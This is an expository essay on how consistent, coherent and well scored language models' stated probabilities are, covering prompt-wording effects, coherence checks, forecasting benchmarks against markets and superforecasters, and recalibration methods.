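Suppose a model puts the chance that a government falls before March at 60% under one wording of the question and 75% under another with the same meaning. One could treat these answers as two forecasts from two forecasters, as no forecast at all, or as one forecast of about 68% with some noise around it. All three positions are defensible, and they lead to different advice about using the number.

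### Each prompt as its own forecaster

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state a principle for judging people or programs that predict one event after another. The forecaster's strategy should affect the verdict only through the forecasts actually issued, so a number the forecaster would have given to a differently worded question doesn't count. On this view, a model with a fixed prompt is a forecaster in the same sense as a weather office, and changing the prompt creates a new forecaster with no record.

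This matches the formulas for the ECE and the Brier score, which use only the confidence a model was asked to state. It is also a sensible warning, because a model's behaviour under one prompt can be a poor guide to its behaviour under another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to answer a question only if their confidence was above a given threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B withheld fewer than 5% of its answers until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, written by another model, Gemma withheld more than 80% of its answers when the threshold was 100%.

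Two prompts can give different numbers for the same events. If one prompt gives 60% for a set of events and the other gives 75%, at most one of them can be calibrated on that set. If 75% of the events happen, the first prompt is 15 points too low there, even if errors elsewhere cancel this out and its overall record at 60% is perfect. (Feinberg and Stewart's test for comparing two forecasters relies on the same idea.) Disagreement between wordings is therefore a sign of miscalibration in some subgroup, and it can be detected before any outcome is known.

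*The calibration question* raises the more basic objection that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any single event. It treats calibration as a property of everything a forecaster believes. If that is right, it seems arbitrary to consider only the numbers a model gives under one prompt.

### One event, one probability

The second position starts from Bruno de Finetti's definition of probability in terms of bets. As Dawid summarises it, your probability for an event is π if you would regard as fair a bet that pays you

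c(A − π),

where A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake c can be positive or negative, so you must be willing to take either side at the same price. With c = 1, you buy for π a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. With c = −1, you sell that ticket.

A system that acts on 60% under one wording and 75% under another will sell the ticket at the first price and buy it back at the second:

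| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket for 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Buys a ticket for 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The system loses 0.15 whatever happens, and the trader on the other side doesn't need to know anything about politics. An insurer could lose money the same way, without a hostile trader, if it used one wording to price its policies and another to decide what to pay for reinsurance. On this view, the system has stated no probability for the event, because there is no single price at which it would take either side of the bet.

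Dawid asks how anyone can give one event two probabilities at once. Two probabilities can differ because they depend on different information, like forecasts made in January and February. A true paraphrase adds no information, so it can't justify a different probability, but some changes of wording do carry information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a description of an everyday scene and a claim about it, followed by a new sentence that made the claim more or less likely. One version introduced the sentence as something the model had learned, and the other as something that "someone said". In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stated probability moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence was presented as hearsay. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, so the smaller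 change is not a sign of incoherence.

But Jhang also changed the prompt to request five weighted probability estimates instead of one. This adds no information about the scene, yet its effect on average movement ranged from a drop of 13.7 points to a rise of 0.5. Recent models therefore still give different numbers for reasons unrelated to the event.

Taken strictly, though, the one-probability view rules out almost any forecast, because even a single prompt can produce different numbers from one sample to the next. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that nobody would discard an election model because it gave a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

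### Stability as a matter of degree

The third position treats each stated number as a noisy reading and takes the mean over several wordings as the forecast. Its supporters can point out that people's reports are noisy too. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that people tend to report figures close to their actual confidence, but that any one report is unreliable. They give no data on how much people's reports vary, so this doesn't show that models are as consistent as people.

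Averaging solves the betting problem. A system that always quotes the mean over the same set of wordings has one price, so nobody can profit by buying at one wording's price and selling at another's. By the variance identity, it also gets a better Brier score on average than a system that picks a wording from that set at random.

The mean still depends on which wordings go into it. Suppose the numbers for one event have a standard deviation of 9 points between wordings. The means of two separate sets of ten wordings will then typically differ by 9 × √(2/10), or about 4 points, compared with 13 points for two single wordings. Paleka and colleagues give an example of how averaging can fail. A forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If it averages each question with its own paraphrase, the first two forecasts become roughly 55% and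 65%, which are still ten points apart.

Keeling and Street briefly consider using many prompts to get around the effects of wording, but object that one would need an independent reason to think the result reveals what the model believes. A user who only wants good forecasts doesn't need such a reason, because a track record can justify using the mean. But that record has to be established by scoring the mean, as with any other forecast. The most workable policy combines the first and third positions by fixing a set of wordings in advance, scoring their mean, and publishing the spread with it. The betting argument remains useful for measuring how much a bettor could lose because of the remaining spread.

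### Coherence checks

Rewording a question is one of many ways to test whether a forecaster contradicts itself. Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, each of which compares a model's probabilities for logically related questions and can be run before the outcome is known. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed five of these checks, both on questions from forecasting websites and on questions generated from news articles.

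| Check | What should hold | Failed, websites | Failed, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Both versions get the same number | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The team measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers. In their version, the price moves as the trader buys or sells. Adapting their formula for negation to two wordings with probabilities p and q gives a guaranteed profit of

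−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

For 60% and 75%, the profit is 0.026. This is less than the 0.15 in the simple bet because the two prices move towards each other and the trader stops when they meet, at 68%. A model fails a check if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a trader could make from a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

The same gap scores worse on this measure near the ends of the scale. If a model gives 89% to an event and 1% to its negation, the sum is again ten points off, but the profit is 0.057. This makes sense because the 89% implies an 11% chance of the negation, and 1% and 11% are very different chances for someone insuring against a disaster.

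Paraphrases failed about as often as negations, so trouble with the word "not" is probably not the main cause. Sampling noise may explain many of the failures. The team asked each question separately, and if single replies near the middle of the scale had a standard deviation of 12 points, about 56% of pairs would fail even with identical prompts. The failure rates for consequence and conjunction are lower partly because those checks only set limits, leaving some room for noise.

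More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the relationship depended on the coherence check. Across the forecasters that did better than a constant 50%, violations of the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The corresponding correlations were 0.57 and 0.13 for the paraphrase check, and 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check. One likely reason is that a forecaster that says 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The team tested only a small number of forecasters and acknowledges that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

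Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its numbers to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. The adjusted numbers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

Yamin and colleagues ran a similar check in their medical tasks. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of a disease. It also estimates that 40% of such patients have a certain symptom, and that the chance of disease is 50% with the symptom and 10% without it. The first estimate should then have been 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The language models' errors on this check were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on real outcomes, and no model was consistently best.

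### Whether decisions follow the stated number

A stated probability could be coherent and still have no connection to what the model does. To test for a connection, Yamin and colleagues asked for a probability in one conversation and, in another, for a decision about the same patient: diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They didn't assume they knew how heavily the model weighted each kind of mistake. Even so, two conditions should hold if the stated probability drives the decisions.

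First, the decision should contain no information about the patient that the stated probability lacks. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients and 30 of them have the disease, so it is perfectly calibrated. It diagnoses the disease in 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 (60%) have it, compared with 18 of the other 80 (22.5%). The model's decisions therefore used information that the 30% left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better when the disease is present.

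The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the numbers didn't help. The failures were often small. Adding the model's decision to its stated number as a predictor of the disease reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of this reduction may be due to noise, because the model made the decision in a separate conversation. A second reading of the same evidence could improve the prediction even if one underlying probability produced both the number and the decision. The second condition held more often. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, and only one, Llama on children with fever, showed a clear reversal.

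Kumaran and colleagues studied a simpler decision, whether to answer a question. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, first answered 1,000 four-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer with one of ten verbal labels. The team also computed a confidence from the token probabilities. They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer every question.

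Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet in all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities and question difficulty. The confidence a model states is therefore related to what it later does, as Kumaran also found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

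To test whether confidence causes abstention, the team changed Gemma's internal activity. They took the average activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence questions, and added the difference to the activity on new questions. At the strongest setting, Gemma abstained on 7% of questions. When the team subtracted the difference instead, it abstained on 66.5%.

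This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that something is confidence in the answer. The team had chosen the 50 questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining, so the intervention may partly push the model directly towards answering. They attribute 67% of its effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the answers. But Gemma always wrote the most likely option, so such a shift is nearly the same as abstaining less. The intervention also acted on the model's internal state, so it doesn't show that the stated number causes anything.

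Decisions also depend on wording, as in Gemma's response to the 20 paraphrases, so they aren't a neutral standard for judging stated numbers either. The prompt that offered the option to abstain also included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and the statement that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A mismatch between a number and a decision could therefore come from the wording of either request.

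### Attributing degrees of belief

Keeling and Street distinguish two ways of understanding a degree of belief, which philosophers call a *credence*. Behaviourists treat credences as a summary of an agent's choices, the numbers that reproduce those choices when combined with the agent's preferences. Mentalists treat them as real internal states that help to cause the behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually have the mentalist view in mind, because they want models to be honest about their internal states.

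The tests by Yamin and colleagues provide behaviourist evidence. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both of their conditions, its choices match those of a roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated probabilities. The match would hold only for the cases tested, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass the tests.

Kumaran and colleagues address the mentalist question more directly. They found that Gemma's internal activity just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence. Neither measure added much beyond that activity. A single internal state that feeds both measures would be a natural candidate for a credence. But Keeling and Street warn that a state that predicts whether a claim is true need not be a belief. It could be a desire that the claim be true,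 which would also predict its truth if the model happened to desire true things.

They conclude that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods might fail to measure credences even if they exist. When replies are sampled randomly, whether a model reports its credence correctly depends partly on chance. Repeated sampling helps, but the spread of replies then depends on settings the user chooses. Wording raises a similar problem for token probabilities. A model can give different probabilities of "yes" to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and any rule that takes its credence from one of these favours that wording arbitrarily. The later experiments weaken the suspicion that stated confidence is just text, but they don't solve the wording problem.

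A computer model of the atmosphere has no beliefs about rain, but people rely on its probabilities because of its record. A language model's stated confidence can be useful for forecasting in the same way, whether or not it reflects a belief.

### How much stability each use needs

Someone who uses one fixed prompt to decide which answers to check has little need for the model's stated confidence to be stable across wordings. The AUROC and calibration measured with that prompt apply as long as the prompt, the model and the type of question stay the same. But users of a public chatbot write their own prompts, so measurements made with the developer's wording are of little use unless the stated confidence is stable across the wordings those users choose.

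When a decision depends on a cutoff, the effect of wording depends on how the spread between wordings compares with the distance from their average to the cutoff. Suppose a model's average over many wordings is 85%, the standard deviation between wordings is 9 points, and the user acts at 80% or above. If the numbers follow a bell curve, a single wording will fall below the cutoff about 29% of the time, and the mean of ten wordings will fall below it about 4% of the time. If the average were 99%, the choice of wording would rarely change the decision.

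Setting prices is more demanding, because a trader can look for the wording with the biggest error. The gap between the probabilities the system gives for different wordings must be smaller than the margin it charges. Its probabilities for related events must also be consistent, or a trader can profit by combining bets on an event, its negation and its consequences.

For questions about the distant future, coherence may be the only property of a forecast that anyone can test for years. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks for this purpose, using questions that resolve by 2028. Failing more often than noise would explain is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but passing is only weak evidence that they are reliable, especially on checks that a forecaster who always answered 50% would pass.

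The strictest standard applies when the number is supposed to explain a decision. If a medical system advises against a scan and gives a 5% risk as the reason, the explanation is accurate only if that 5% led to the advice. The number must therefore stay the same when the question is reworded, and it must contain everything about the risk that the system used in deciding. None of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested fully met the second requirement.

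## Scoring stated probabilities of future events

The Brier score, the ECE and the AUROC work the same way for forecasts of events as for answers to quiz questions. But forecasts are harder to test fairly because the outcomes are only known later, the model's training data may include them, one cause can decide many events, and there is often a market price the model could copy.

### Late outcomes

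According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the ideal test is to ask a model about future events and score its predictions as the outcomes become known. By the time enough outcomes are known, the developer has often replaced the model.

Scoring too early can also bias the result. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 governments a 20% chance of falling this year, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. By the end of June, about ten governments have fallen and the other 90 questions are still open. If researchers score only the resolved questions, every government they score has fallen, so the forecasts look 80 points too low. Scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier, avoids this bias.

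Another way to shorten the wait is to use a provisional outcome. *ForecastBench* (2025), a presentation on a continuously updated test of the same name, describes scoring market questions against the crowd's current forecast until the questions resolve. During that time, a model gets the best score by matching the crowd's forecast, even if the crowd is wrong.

### Outcomes in the training data

Researchers can avoid waiting by asking about events that have already resolved. But a model that has memorized an outcome isn't forecasting it, and even a small share of memorized outcomes can distort the results. Suppose 32% of the events happened. Always stating 32% would give a Brier score of about 0.22. A model that has memorized one outcome in seven and states 32% for the rest would score about 0.19, and would appear to have some forecasting skill.

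Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. This date is often an estimate, and later training can add newer facts. Web search can also leak outcomes, because a page that appeared before the event may have changed since. Recording forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes avoids both problems.

### Events with a common cause

The day after the US elections of November 2026, Good Judgment published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which compared its forecasts for 16 races with Polymarket's. The firm sells forecasts by *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Polymarket is a prediction market, where the price of a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens is used as the event's probability. The Alaska race was still undecided. If the Democrat won it, the superforecasters' Brier score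 would be 0.086 and Polymarket's 0.101. Otherwise, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

Four races account for most of the superforecasters' lead over the market. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did in Iowa (52% against 43%), Kansas (55% against 53%), Ohio (85% against 74%) and Michigan (84% against 75%), and all four Democrats won. The squared errors in these races differ by a total of 0.195, which averaged over all 16 races is 0.012 of the 0.015 lead. If a national swing decided all four races, they amount to one correct judgment rather than four, which makes the lead less certain.

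### A procedure for resolved questions

1. Choose questions that resolve after the training cutoff of every model in the test, and score them only after their deadlines.
2. Calculate what the base rate would have scored on the same questions and, if there was a market, what its price would have scored at the time of the forecast.
3. Compare two models question by question, using only the questions that both answered. Calculate the interval for the average difference by resampling whole groups of related questions.
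4. Report the reliability term, the resolution and the uncertainty term next to the Brier score.

The question-by-question comparison removes the effect of variation in question difficulty, so it can reveal a difference that two separate confidence intervals would hide.

### 3,000 Polymarket questions without search

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) reports a test called Resolved Market Forecasting that follows most of this procedure. The test gave six models the text of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket's records, without search or market prices. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. The table covers the later group.

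| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

Stating the base rate for every question gives an error of about 0.216. The four Claude models reduced that error by 11% to 15%, a real but small gain. The smaller Qwen model would have done better by stating the base rate every time.

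Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017), although the separate intervals for their scores overlap. This was one of five comparisons, so a difference whose interval barely excludes zero could be due to chance.

For Opus, Li and colleagues also split the score into its three terms, without naming the version:

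| Term | Events up to the end of 2024 | Events from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0.023 (0.016 to 0.034) | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.021) |
| Resolution | 0.048 (0.040 to 0.061) | 0.034 (0.027 to 0.045) |
| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus was better calibrated on the later events but worse at separating those that happened from those that didn't. One would expect this if the model partly remembered the earlier outcomes and stated more cautious probabilities when it couldn't remember. But the intervals overlap, and judging by their widths, each change is only about two standard errors. The questions also differ between the two periods, so memory may not be the cause.

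The 0.014 improvement in the raw score is misleading because the uncertainty term fell by 0.018, so the later questions were easier for anyone who knew the base rate. Opus's advantage over the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022.

Li and colleagues treat events from 30 June 2025 onwards as "post-cutoff" for all the models, but they list later cutoffs for some of them. Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff of January 2026, and about 490 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before then. Opus 4.6 has this problem with only about 50 of its 1,501 questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5, so there is little sign that it benefited from its later cutoff.

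They also conclude that a question's topic affects the score far more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. These are raw scores, reported without each topic's base rate, so the gap may only reflect more lopsided outcomes on the weather questions. Some topics also have very few questions. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

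None of the six models is among the newest, and a model with search would probably do better. The test also has no market prices for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better a well-informed forecaster could have done.

### Borrowed calibration and resolution

The mathematician Niall MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a contest at the University of York to forecast World Cup football matches. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and, to protect the lead, switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers'. The head of department, in second place, had used probabilities from the bookmakers' odds throughout.

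Copying market prices works because they are usually good forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, though they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

Suppose a market prices 50 events at 80% and another 50 at 20%, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second happen. The prices are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.09, an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.16. A model that copies them gets the same scores without knowing anything about the events. Its calibration and resolution both come from the market, so it would have neither on a question without one.

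A model's forecasts may match the betting odds on a match even if it didn't copy them, because forecasters who read the same team news tend to agree. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models with web search forecast all 104 matches about a day ahead. The models' probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the odds in every forecast, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to them despite mentioning them in only 12% of its forecasts.

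None of the four models had a better Brier score than the odds, although the best came very close (0.4705 against 0.4688). The scale runs from 0 to 2 because a match has three possible results. Gemini had the best expected calibration error (ECE), 0.068, but the worst Brier score, 0.483. Ding and colleagues conclude that calibration distinguishes the models even though accuracy doesn't. But with 104 matches in up to ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE between 0.07 and 0.12, which is the range they found.

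### Scoring against the price

To measure what a model adds, one can subtract its Brier score from the market's on the same events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, call the difference the Alpha Score:

alpha = market's Brier score − model's Brier score.

A model that copies the price scores exactly zero. Since both forecasters face the same events, the uncertainty term cancels and leaves

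alpha = (model's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability term − model's reliability term).

A model can score better than the market by being better calibrated or by better separating events that happen from those that don't (resolution). If the market is already well calibrated, almost all of the gain has to come from resolution.

For example, suppose the market's probability is 60% and the model's is 80%. If the event happens, the model's squared error is lower than the market's by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If it doesn't, the model's squared error is higher by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Their average squared errors are equal when the true chance is 70%, halfway between the two probabilities, and the model's is lower when the true chance is closer to its own probability than to the market's.

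Single results are noisy. If the true chance is q, the market says b and the model says p, the variance of alpha for one event is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to work out how many events a test needs. They assume that the model typically differs from the price by 15 points, that events are independent and close to 50% likely, and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 then takes about 350 events, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400. A model that differs from the price by only five points, and gives the correct probability each time, gains just 0.0025 per event on average, which would take about 2,500 events to detect. Their leaderboard contains simulated forecasters under the names of real models, so it isn't evidence about those models.

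Some researchers divide by the market's score instead of subtracting from it. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, use

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score).

Ten models gave probabilities for the outcomes of 150 markets on the US exchange Kalshi at five points in each market's life, without being given the price. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill of +0.167 just after the markets opened, −0.136 halfway through and −0.829 just before they closed. All ten models were worse than the market overall. They did best when the price was close to 50%, where seven of the ten beat the market.

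The pattern is plausible, because a new market has had few trades and the price in a late one already reflects most of the news. But the ratio exaggerates the late failures. If the market scores 0.02 and the model 0.037, the skill is −0.85, although the scores differ by only 0.017. MacKay also notes that such a ratio isn't a proper score when the comparison forecast varies and both forecasts are scored on the actual events. Subtracting one score from the other avoids this problem, because the market's score doesn't depend on what the model states. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their five forecasts for each market are all scored on the same outcome.

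### Information that the price lacks

Subtracting the market's score changes what counts as zero, but it doesn't change the ranking of models that answered the same questions. It also doesn't show whether a model knows something that the market doesn't. Take the 100 events priced at 80% and 20%, and suppose that a model that hasn't seen the prices sorts them into two halves:

| Market price | Model's number | Events | Happened |
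|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 25 | 24 |
| 80% | 34% | 25 | 16 |
| 20% | 66% | 25 | 9 |
| 20% | 34% | 25 | 1 |

The model is calibrated, since 33 of its 50 events at 66% happened and 17 of its 50 at 34%. Its Brier score is 0.224 and the market's is 0.16, so its alpha is −0.064. But someone who knew this record and used both the model's probability and the market price could state 96%, 64%, 36% and 4% for the four rows and score 0.134, which is better than the model or the market alone.

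Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured this kind of improvement with the logarithmic score. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a model's forecast to the market price improved the score by about 0.001 on average, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. In the only round with published human forecasts, adding superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09. Raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 77% improves the score by about 0.09, while raising it from 70% to 70.1% improves it by about 0.001.

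The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Vaticinus also develops forecasting systems. Systems from outside teams that did their own research seemed to add slightly more than the standard models, but the evidence was weak.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 250 *market questions* from four forecasting platforms and 250 *dataset questions* generated from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google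 DeepMind.

Cassi's system generates search queries, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its success doesn't show that a probability from one model and one prompt is equally good. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. The tests found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

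The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters, who answered once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty to make the two comparable, as it explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. For a market question, the institute uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty, so the adjusted score measures performance relative to the market price.

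In spring 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that this is an extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, it added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update, though they normally work and update better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the old human forecasts as a caveat and says that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. A reader of the institute's earlier announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the human benchmark favours the humans, because the benchmark is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

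The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results had appeared by early December.

### Did the systems copy the price?

Good Judgment's other main objection is that many systems on ForecastBench receive the market price along with the question. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. A high correlation is partly unavoidable, because about half of the market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will agree with most of those prices.

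Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would score. ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier score to an index,

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so that 100 is perfect and always stating 50% gives 50. The table shows the index for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's standard models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
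| The supplied price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The standard models get nearly all their skill on these questions from the price, yet they do worse than they would have by copying it. Good Judgment's suspicion therefore seems right for most entries. It doesn't explain Cassi's result, which is well above both prices. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one wrote that the current price seemed about right.

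The evidence that anyone beats the market price is still weak. Cassi's adjusted Brier score was better than the market's by 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters' was better by 0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035, on only 57 resolved questions. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that none was demonstrably better than the market and 442 were worse. The count of 442 is somewhat harsh, because the test uses the price on the due date, while the price in the prompt was ten days older and had a Brier score about 0.008 worse. An entry that copied the price in its prompt exactly would also have scored slightly worse than the market.

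The index for a fixed set of forecasts can also change as the question pool changes. In spring 2026, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the same superforecasts had an index of 75.6, because the newer questions in the pool were harder and the index adds their average difficulty back in. Human and AI scores from different dates are therefore not comparable. The choice of scale also affects predictions of progress. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the institute extended past trends and predicted parity in March 2027 using Brier scores and in May 2027 using the index. It announced likely parity well before either date.

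Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave a probability of 100%, while market prices implied one in the low 90s. This difference is weak evidence of better judgment, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.0064.

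### Live contests between people and AI systems

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to show which team is better (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

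This is probably better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench, because the AI systems and the professionals answered the same questions at the same time. It applies only to the best systems. A team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12.1 points.

Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. But he reports that a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Progress in AI has also been hard for everyone to forecast. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss proves little, but forecasters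 who underestimate the pace of AI will be wrong in the same direction on many questions.

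## Improving the numbers by recalibration and by training

Developers can improve a model's stated confidence by correcting the numbers after the model writes them or by training the model to write better ones. Correcting them afterwards, called recalibration, can remove most of the calibration error, but it adds no information about which answers are right. Training can add such information because it changes how the model produces the numbers.

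### Recalibration on held-out data

Recalibration needs held-out data, meaning answers of known correctness that are not used in the final scoring. A user who learns Model B's record from one batch of answers can read its 95% as 90% and its 85% as 30% in the next. If the model behaves the same way in both batches, its Brier score falls from 0.3025 to 0.15 and its ECE falls from 0.30 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.8125 and the resolution at 0.09, because recalibration doesn't change how the answers are ranked or grouped by confidence.

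The better calibration helps a user who acts only on answers given at least an 80% chance of being right. Before, this user acted on all 100 answers, and 40 were wrong. Now the user acts on 50, and five are wrong.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Looking up a separate frequency of correct answers for each stated number works if the model uses few numbers and the data contain many answers at each. If a number appeared only three times, its frequency is mostly noise, and if it never appeared, there is no frequency to look up. Fitting a curve through all the data deals with both problems.

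*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for another type of classifier, fits an S-shaped curve:

recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the stated confidence, and a and b are the values that best fit the held-out outcomes. For Model B, a is about 30.4 and b about −26.7. The curve turns 95% into 90% and 85% into 30%, as before, but it also covers numbers that Model B has never used. It would turn 90% into 66% and 100% into 98%.

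Platt scaling needs little data because it estimates only two values. As long as a is positive, the curve always rises, so it never maps two different confidence numbers to the same value or changes the AUROC. However, the curve has a fixed shape, which may not match the model's actual errors.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it can correct more kinds of error but needs more data. It can also merge different confidence levels into one, as it did for the third model in the discussion of bins, which was right more often at 90% than at 95%.

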